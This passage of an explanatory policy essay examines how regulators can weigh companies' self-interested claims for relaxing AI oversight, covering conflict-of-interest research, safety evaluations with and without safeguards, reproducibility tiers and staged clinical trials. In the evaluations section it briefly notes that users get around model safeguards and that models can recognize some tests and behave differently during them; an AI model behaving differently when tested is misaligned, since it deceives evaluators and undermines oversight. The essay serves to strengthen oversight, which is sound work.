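| Evidence that the product is safe | Chance of it if safe | Chance of it if unsafe | Ratio | Belief rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says so | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
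| An independent trial finds so | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| A rival that would lose sales says so | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |

The company's financial interest makes its statement weaker evidence, but the statement still slightly raises the probability that the claim is true. A listener who thought the claim 50% likely before the company spoke would therefore be mistaken to lower that estimate just because the company stood to gain.

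The company's silence would be much more informative than its praise. The company would stay silent 5% of the time if the product were safe and 20% of the time if it were not, so silence would reduce the listener's belief that the product is safe to 20%.

The rival would usually keep quiet about a safe product, but it would almost never praise an unsafe one, so its praise is about as good evidence of safety as the trial. This reasoning holds only if the listener has understood the speaker's interests correctly. For example, Anthropic's request for regulation would count for much less if the rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.

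The same arithmetic applies if the company runs five trials, each as good as the independent one, and publishes only the best. A safe product is almost certain to pass at least one, and an unsafe product has a 23% chance of doing so. The ratio falls from 16 to 4.4, so one published success should raise the listener's belief to 82% instead of 94%.

The listener's initial estimate also matters. If the listener had given the product only a 10% chance of being safe, the company's word would raise that to 12% and the independent trial would raise it to 64%. All these inputs are invented, and in a real dispute people would disagree most about how often the company would call an unsafe product safe.

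### Why disclosure is a weak remedy

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that listeners can discount what they hear. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can backfire. In their experiment, students guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average:

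| | Shared interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right only because high and low guesses canceled out. Cain and colleagues think some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Others may have felt freer to mislead people who had received a warning.

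The students tended to undervalue the jars even when they had no reason to mislead anyone, which makes the result harder to interpret. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment with house prices, which people estimated more accurately. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed.

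Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which some advisers gained if people chose the worse of two gambles. When these advisers recommended the worse gamble, 52% of people agreed if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but felt that refusing would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. They were far less likely to comply when they learned about the conflict privately from someone else.

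A regulator reading a company's submission alone is under less pressure of that kind. Regulators can also seek a second opinion, and people in one of the experiments gave biased advice less weight when they received unbiased advice at the same time. But even with disclosure, the reader still has to guess how large the bias is, as with the JAMA essay on medical AI.

Many people don't disclose their interests. In Singh and colleagues' review, none of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators declared that interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a paper on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies, including one who was a vice president at Meta. Loewenstein and colleagues still think people deserve this information, but warn against letting disclosure replace efforts to remove the conflict of interest.

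### Why sincerity is no safeguard

Cain points to research suggesting that bias from a conflict of interest is more often unintentional and unconscious than deliberate, and that people who think of such a conflict as a temptation to lie, as most do, will underestimate how far it can distort advice.

In the coin experiment, advisers also wrote down what they privately thought each jar was worth, and earned more if they were right. Those who gained from high guesses put the value at nearly $17 on average, compared with $15.62 for those who gained from accurate ones. The first group may have partly persuaded themselves that the jars were worth more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

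The calculation in the previous example is the same whether or not the company is sincere. If a company would convince itself 80% of the time that an unsafe product was safe, its safety claim is no stronger evidence than the same claim from a company that would lie 80% of the time.

### Critics have interests too

The same calculation applies to a campaign group's warning that a product is dangerous. If the group would give the warning 95% of the time when the product is dangerous and 80% of the time when it is safe, the warning raises a listener's estimate that the product is dangerous from 50% to 54%. The group might warn about a safe product because it depends on donors who expect warnings, or because its staff have built their reputations on them. Loewenstein and colleagues count power and status among the interests that can conflict with a professional's duties.

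Academics who criticize the industry also have careers to protect, and independence is hard to achieve. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended. Universities and civil society groups, like companies, cite their own research when they write to US regulators.

Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google questioned research by one of its critics, the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, because the group received money from Oracle, which has an incentive to hurt Google. That funding was a reason to check the research but not to reject it, and the same is true of research that Google funds.

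Some sources deserve more doubt than others. A company that has run five trials can hide four of them, whereas a campaign group usually has no trials to hide. The group can still quote only the published studies that suit it, but anyone can look up the ones it left out.

Critics can also make statements against their own interests, as the AMA did when it accepted in its October 2026 framework that AI could take over some of physicians' work. That concession would count for less if the AMA thought states were about to license autonomous AI anyway and wanted to secure strict conditions first.

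## How can a regulator or researcher test such a claim?

Knowing who profits from a claim helps a regulator decide how much to rely on the speaker's word, but the regulator still has to decide whether to loosen the rule. One way to decide is to follow six steps, examining the claim and its evidence before considering the speaker, because people who first learn that a company would make millions from an exemption may judge its evidence less fairly.

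### Stating the claim exactly

Many ethical arguments for less oversight are too vague to test. In a passage that Medical Economics quotes, Emanuel and colleagues write that keeping humans in the loop is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance," but they don't name a rule to change. As epocrates points out, regulation and liability are both based on the assumption that a clinician is supervising, and insurers have no payment category for care without one. Changing only one of these would leave the others in place.

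A testable claim specifies the control to be removed, the outcome, the people affected and the alternative. For example, a clinic could test the claim that fewer adults with a suspected urinary infection would still be ill after two weeks if they could get a prescription from an AI without a doctor's approval than if a doctor decided with the AI's advice.

Whether such a claim holds often depends on what people would have without the AI system. Software that reads X-rays slightly worse than a radiologist could help patients at a rural hospital that has no radiologist at night, but harm patients at a city hospital that used it to replace one.

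Restating a claim can also show that part of it is missing. For example, the complaint about a "patchwork" of state AI laws doesn't include an outcome. To test it, someone has to specify the problem the patchwork causes, such as safety staff filling in duplicate forms when they could be testing models.

### Sorting the evidence

The next step is to ask whether each piece of evidence measures an outcome or a process, and who controlled the data:

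| | The developer controlled the data | Others controlled the data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Waymo's crash rates | Studies of false alarms and deaths after hospitals adopted older mammography software |
| Process measure | Google's tests of AMIE with actors | The 2024 review of experiments on people working with AI |

Process measures are cheaper and available sooner than outcome measures, so regulators can't ignore them. But someone has to show that a better process leads to better outcomes, and the Kenyan trial could not clearly show this.

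Whoever controls the data can choose which results to publish, as drug companies did. The degree of control varies. Outsiders can partly check Waymo's figures, so those figures deserve more trust than a bare percentage in an advertisement.

### Matching the evidence to the exemption

Evidence that justifies a small exemption may not justify a large one. Suppose an AI treats 300 patients and none of them comes to serious harm. Under the "rule of three", a rough statistical rule for such cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is no higher than 3 divided by the number of patients, which here is 1%. A 1% rate would mean about 10 serious harms a year if the exemption covers a clinic with 1,000 patients a year, but about 10,000 if it covers a million.

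An exemption can also last too long or, like the one Harrison.ai wanted, cover too many kinds of product. By contrast, NHTSA needed much less evidence to give companies a few extra days to report crashes, because it would still get the reports.

### Checking the speaker

A company's filings, draft bills and lobbying letters are often more informative than its speeches. Investors can sue over a misleading securities filing, and a draft bill such as Anthropic's has to specify who can block a model.

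A mismatch between a company's public and private positions needs explaining, but it doesn't prove deceit. OpenAI may have changed its mind between asking for voluntary rules in March 2025 and mandatory ones in September 2026. Filings are also biased, because lawyers list remote risks to protect the company from lawsuits. A company that takes the same position everywhere may still be wrong.

A regulator or researcher can also look for people who hold the same view without the same stake. According to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Wachter argued in a book that AI-aided physicians would provide the best care and that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class." Yet in a passage that his critics quote in their reply, Wachter accepts that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" of an AI that has the right facts. Prasad, who criticized the essay's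 disclosures, calls its view of AI's future plausible. Neither physician has an obvious reason to want physicians replaced.

When others agree with the claim, the regulator should check which part they accept. Wachter thinks Emanuel and colleagues neglect what physicians contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing a treatment, so his agreement supports their claim about accuracy but not the removal of doctors. Agreement also adds little evidence if everyone relies on the same few studies.

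### Offering a conditional version

Finally, the regulator can offer the company what it wants as a limited trial, with a stopping rule set in advance and a date when the permission expires. A company that believes its product is safe should expect to pass, while one with private doubts risks producing public evidence against itself.

A company might still have good reasons to refuse. It might fear that the regulator will stop the trial after one unlucky week, or that the trial will cost more than a small firm can afford. The regulator can address the first worry by asking the company to propose its own stopping rule. If the company can't name a result that would make it accept the control, its position doesn't depend on the evidence, and its advocacy is probably motivated.

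A company's acceptance of conditions is informative only if they are demanding. Almost any company would accept the provisional license in the Cicero Institute's model bill, which requires little more than the company's own assurances.

### Four claims compared

| | Crash reports on driver assistance | Physician review | Radiology exemption | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, restated | Ending the reports would save money without hiding defects | For some tasks, patients would do better with AI alone than with a doctor using AI | Companies with one clearance could sell similar software sooner without more harmful errors | One national law would protect people at least as well as several state laws |
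| Main evidence | Estimates of the cost of reporting | Simulations, and one study of 461 real visits | Few reported adverse events | Counts of state bills |
| Does it support the size of the request? | No, because the reports have informed numerous investigations | Only for trials of narrow tasks | No, because the three types of software need different tests | No, because most bills never become law and many concern other subjects |
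| Filings and drafts | The carmakers' group also offered to support a database that would block state reporting rules | Emanuel also supports licensing AI | The petition gave the FDA no way to assess each monitoring plan | OpenAI's request changed repeatedly |
| Views of people with other interests | Two senators agree that mileage is missing, but want more reporting | Some physicians accept the claim about accuracy | Radiologists accept that the rules fit AI badly; one vendor that might have benefited objected | Anthropic saw a case for federal oversight but opposed preemption in 2025 |
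| Conditional version | Fewer reports of minor damage in return for mileage | A randomized trial | A temporary exemption for one type of software, with an independent registry | State laws lapse only when equivalent national duties take effect |
| Result | Keep the reports | Run the trial | Refuse the petition, but test the narrower version | Pass the national law first |

The claim about physician review is the best supported. It has some evidence from real patients and some support from doctors, and a trial could settle much of what remains uncertain. Vinod and Neal Khosla, who make this claim, have perhaps the most obvious financial stake of anyone in these four disputes, so a regulator who ranked the claims by financial interest would probably have put it last.

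The carmakers' request does worst, mainly because it would remove easily collected evidence that regulators need to judge the cars. NHTSA could instead offer the conditional version, dropping reports of minor damage for any company that submits its mileage for each version of its software. The offer would also help show what the carmakers want, since companies that mainly wanted better statistics should welcome it.

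Harrison.ai's petition failed because the company asked for too broad an exemption. The FDA's refusal doesn't show whether the narrower exemption would work, because nobody has tested it.

Much of the evidence about preemption is in the laws themselves, though no experiment can settle the argument for it. A lawyer can list every duty in the state laws and check whether the national bill contains an equivalent for each. Labs could help by publishing how many hours they spent complying with SB 53 in 2026 and how much of that work they had to repeat under another state's law.

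### Public records and outside experts

US agencies post most proposed rules and the comments on them in public dockets, so anyone can compare what a company tells regulators with what it says in its advertising. Dockets can also show what kinds of evidence each side relies on. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that opponents of FDA tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed.

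But dockets are incomplete, and they don't show who influenced the result. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments on AI that agencies had not made public. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule may match an industry's preferences because the industry had the better argument, rather than because it captured the regulator. Counting how often an agency cites a company's comments can also mislead, because in a study they cite of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

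Conflict-of-interest rules limit whom an agency can ask for expert advice. Under US law, outside experts who serve on advisory committees as temporary government employees generally can't take part in matters that affect their own finances, unless the agency grants a waiver. These rules work better for detecting share ownership than a profession's common interest in keeping its work. An agency that applies them strictly may lose the people who know the technology best. One compromise is to let people with conflicts answer questions but not vote, as industry representatives do on the FDA's device panels.

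Independent evaluators can look at data that nobody has submitted to a docket. They are most useful when they can choose their own questions and publish without the company's permission. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much evaluators gain from access and how much a company can still limit what the public sees.

### Tests with and without safeguards

Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some answers. Users sometimes get around these safeguards, and anyone who stole the model could remove them.

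Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should therefore test models both without safeguards and with them. The two results lead to four different conclusions:

| | With safeguards, it refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, tests find no dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Probably safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model |
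| Without safeguards, tests find dangerous abilities | Possibly safe as an online service, but not with open weights | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

A company that reports only that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests could be in either row. The argument for exempting open release works only in the top row, so that figure alone isn't enough to support it.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for its o1 model, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta published one vague sentence about whether Llama 3.1 could help people cause chemical, biological or nuclear harm. The survey covers models from 2024, so it is poor evidence of what companies do now.

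Even a company that publishes both results may miss a dangerous ability. A test can show that a model has one, but a test that finds none may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt. Models can now also recognize some tests and behave differently during them.

### Reproducible safety claims

Labs often argue that publishing the details of a safety test would help people misuse the model. This may be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the claim that the model is safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, suggest a way to handle this at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Authors would list each safety claim in their paper and state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and how uncertain the result is. Each claim would then go into one of three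 tiers:

- Public: anyone can get the prompts, code and scoring rules and rerun the test. The claim gets full weight.
- Controlled: a confidential panel sees the sensitive material and publishes a statement on whether it is adequate. The claim gets strong but qualified weight.
- Restricted: nobody outside can see the material. The authors may mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

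The restricted tier is the most useful idea because it lets a lab keep evidence secret without getting full credit for the claim that evidence is meant to support. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" a claim. In their hypothetical example, a company reports that 90 days of monitoring found no rise in incidents, and the result counts only as background. A regulator could also count Harrison.ai's statement about 16 million studies without a reported serious incident only as background.

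They think such rules are needed because the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety results because key sections were redacted.

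In its pilot, the confidential panel would review at most five papers per conference cycle. Few people are qualified to serve on it, and many of them have worked with the labs, so the proposal would exclude anyone who had collaborated with a paper's authors in the past five years. A bigger weakness is that a conference can set rules only for papers researchers submit to it. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the legitimacy of peer review. That may persuade a lab's researchers, but the lab can still release a model based on its own report. Regulators could close this gap by applying the same three tiers to the evidence companies send them.

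### Scoring governance proposals

A regulator or legislator may also have to compare hundreds of proposed rules. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores a policy's text on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. These are divided into 31 narrower topics, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The tool splits a document into 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to each topic, and keeps the closest match.

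A tool that scores policies on five subjects can help a reader find the relevant parts of a long bill, or notice that a "safety" bill is mostly about industrial policy. Its developers selected 91 policies as models for the five subjects, and 73 of them scored highest on their assigned subject. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same policies were used to develop the tool. The developers then applied it to 883 other documents and found similar patterns.

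The scores can't show whether a bill strengthens or weakens oversight because, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge, the tool doesn't distinguish whether a provision "promotes, restricts, or exempts" something. A bill that required labs to report incidents and a bill that banned states from requiring such reports could therefore get similar scores for incident reporting. The tool also keeps only the closest passage, so one strong paragraph can raise the score of a long bill that otherwise ignores the subject. The tool is useful for deciding which passages to read, but someone still has to read them to see what they do to oversight.

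### The FTC's inquiry

Most of these tools depend on companies' cooperation, but the FTC can demand documents and testimony when it suspects a company of treating consumers unfairly or deceiving them. In October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials. Investigators could then compare what each company told customers about safety with what its staff knew.

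CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the investigation had begun that summer. The investigation has not established that either company deceived anyone.

Even a successful case would cover only some ethical arguments for less oversight. The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about a product, but US law protects political speech much more strongly. An exaggerated claim in testimony against a bill is therefore much harder to punish than the same claim in an advertisement. Predictions, such as the claim that a law will help China win, are also hard to prove deceptive.

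The inquiry could also discourage openness. It followed a series of disclosures about safety incidents, and companies that expect a subpoena after each disclosure may write less down. Curi reported that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organizations. If those organizations include evaluators, labs may be more reluctant to share sensitive material with them.

Finally, officials can misuse an investigation. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had just responded to what it considered Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) says the demand appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. But the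 FTC said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, so the evidence of unfair targeting is still weak.

### How the procedure can fail

A regulator can follow all six steps and still reject a true claim because of who made it. To guard against this, the regulator can have a reviewer assess the evidence with the company's name removed, before anyone else considers the company's motives. This takes little effort, though it won't always work, since most people would recognize Waymo from its mileage.

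A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and trust a company because it is established, as Lunit urged the FDA to do in the radiology dispute. Experience is a reason to expect a better application, but the regulator should still review it.

Critics' claims need testing too. The AMA's claim that physicians protect patients from AI errors has mixed support. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six written cases. Half had access to AI suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose suggestions were all accurate. In a 2023 American study of 457 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the unaided level when the clinicians saw biased AI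 predictions. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the AI had used did little to help.

Doctors therefore accept some of the errors that the AMA expects them to catch. But the researchers had planted the errors, and without a doctor's review all of them would have gone uncorrected. The experiments suggest that a doctor's review catches some errors but is not a reliable safeguard.

Regulators, like companies, have an interest in how their own work is judged, so someone outside the agency should audit it. To find out whether the FDA's holds on radiology software protected patients, an auditor could take 50 of the held applications and record whether the company changed its software, its instructions or only its paperwork before clearance.

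### Staged trials

The hardest problem is that some evidence can't exist until a regulator relaxes the control, as Emanuel complained about the rules on autonomous care. Removing the control everywhere would expose everyone to an untested system, but a regulator can relax it in stages. For an AI that treats one common condition, the stages might be:

| Stage | Who decides | Patients | What a good result would show |
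|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctors decide; the AI records a decision that they don't see | 1,000 | Independent experts prefer the AI's decisions when the two differ |
| 2 | The AI decides; a doctor checks each case within a day | 300 | With no serious harm, the rate is probably below 1% |
| 3 | The AI decides; doctors audit a random sample | 3,000 | With no serious harm, the rate is probably below 0.1% |
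| 4 | The AI decides under a two-year license | All eligible patients at licensed clinics | The results hold up in ordinary use |

In the second and third stages, researchers would randomly assign a similar number of patients to doctors who use the AI. Without this comparison group, the trial would measure how safe the AI is but would not test Emanuel and colleagues' claim that it is better than the current arrangement.

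The regulator and the company should agree on the stopping rule before the trial begins. Otherwise, the company could explain away each bad result, or a nervous official could overreact to one. Suppose they agree to end the second stage if the AI's decisions seriously harm three patients. This rule will stop the trial about 94% of the time if the true rate of serious harm is 2%, and will wrongly stop it about 2% of the time if the true rate is 0.2%.

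The expiry date makes the company responsible for producing evidence, because the old rule returns unless the results justify renewal. Harrison.ai's petition had the opposite default, because it would have succeeded if the FDA had missed its deadline. But an expiry date works only if the old rule can return. If clinics dismiss their doctors during the two-year license, officials may feel forced to renew it whatever the results. The license could therefore require clinics to keep enough doctors to take over if it expires.

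Staged trials work much less well for rare disasters. By the rule of three, a regulator would need three million uneventful cases to show that the chance of a disaster in each case was below one in a million, and even one disaster might be unacceptable. A frontier lab can still give a new model to a few vetted users first and stop if problems appear. It can't stop the trial this way after publishing the model's weights, so for open-weight models every stage has to come before release.
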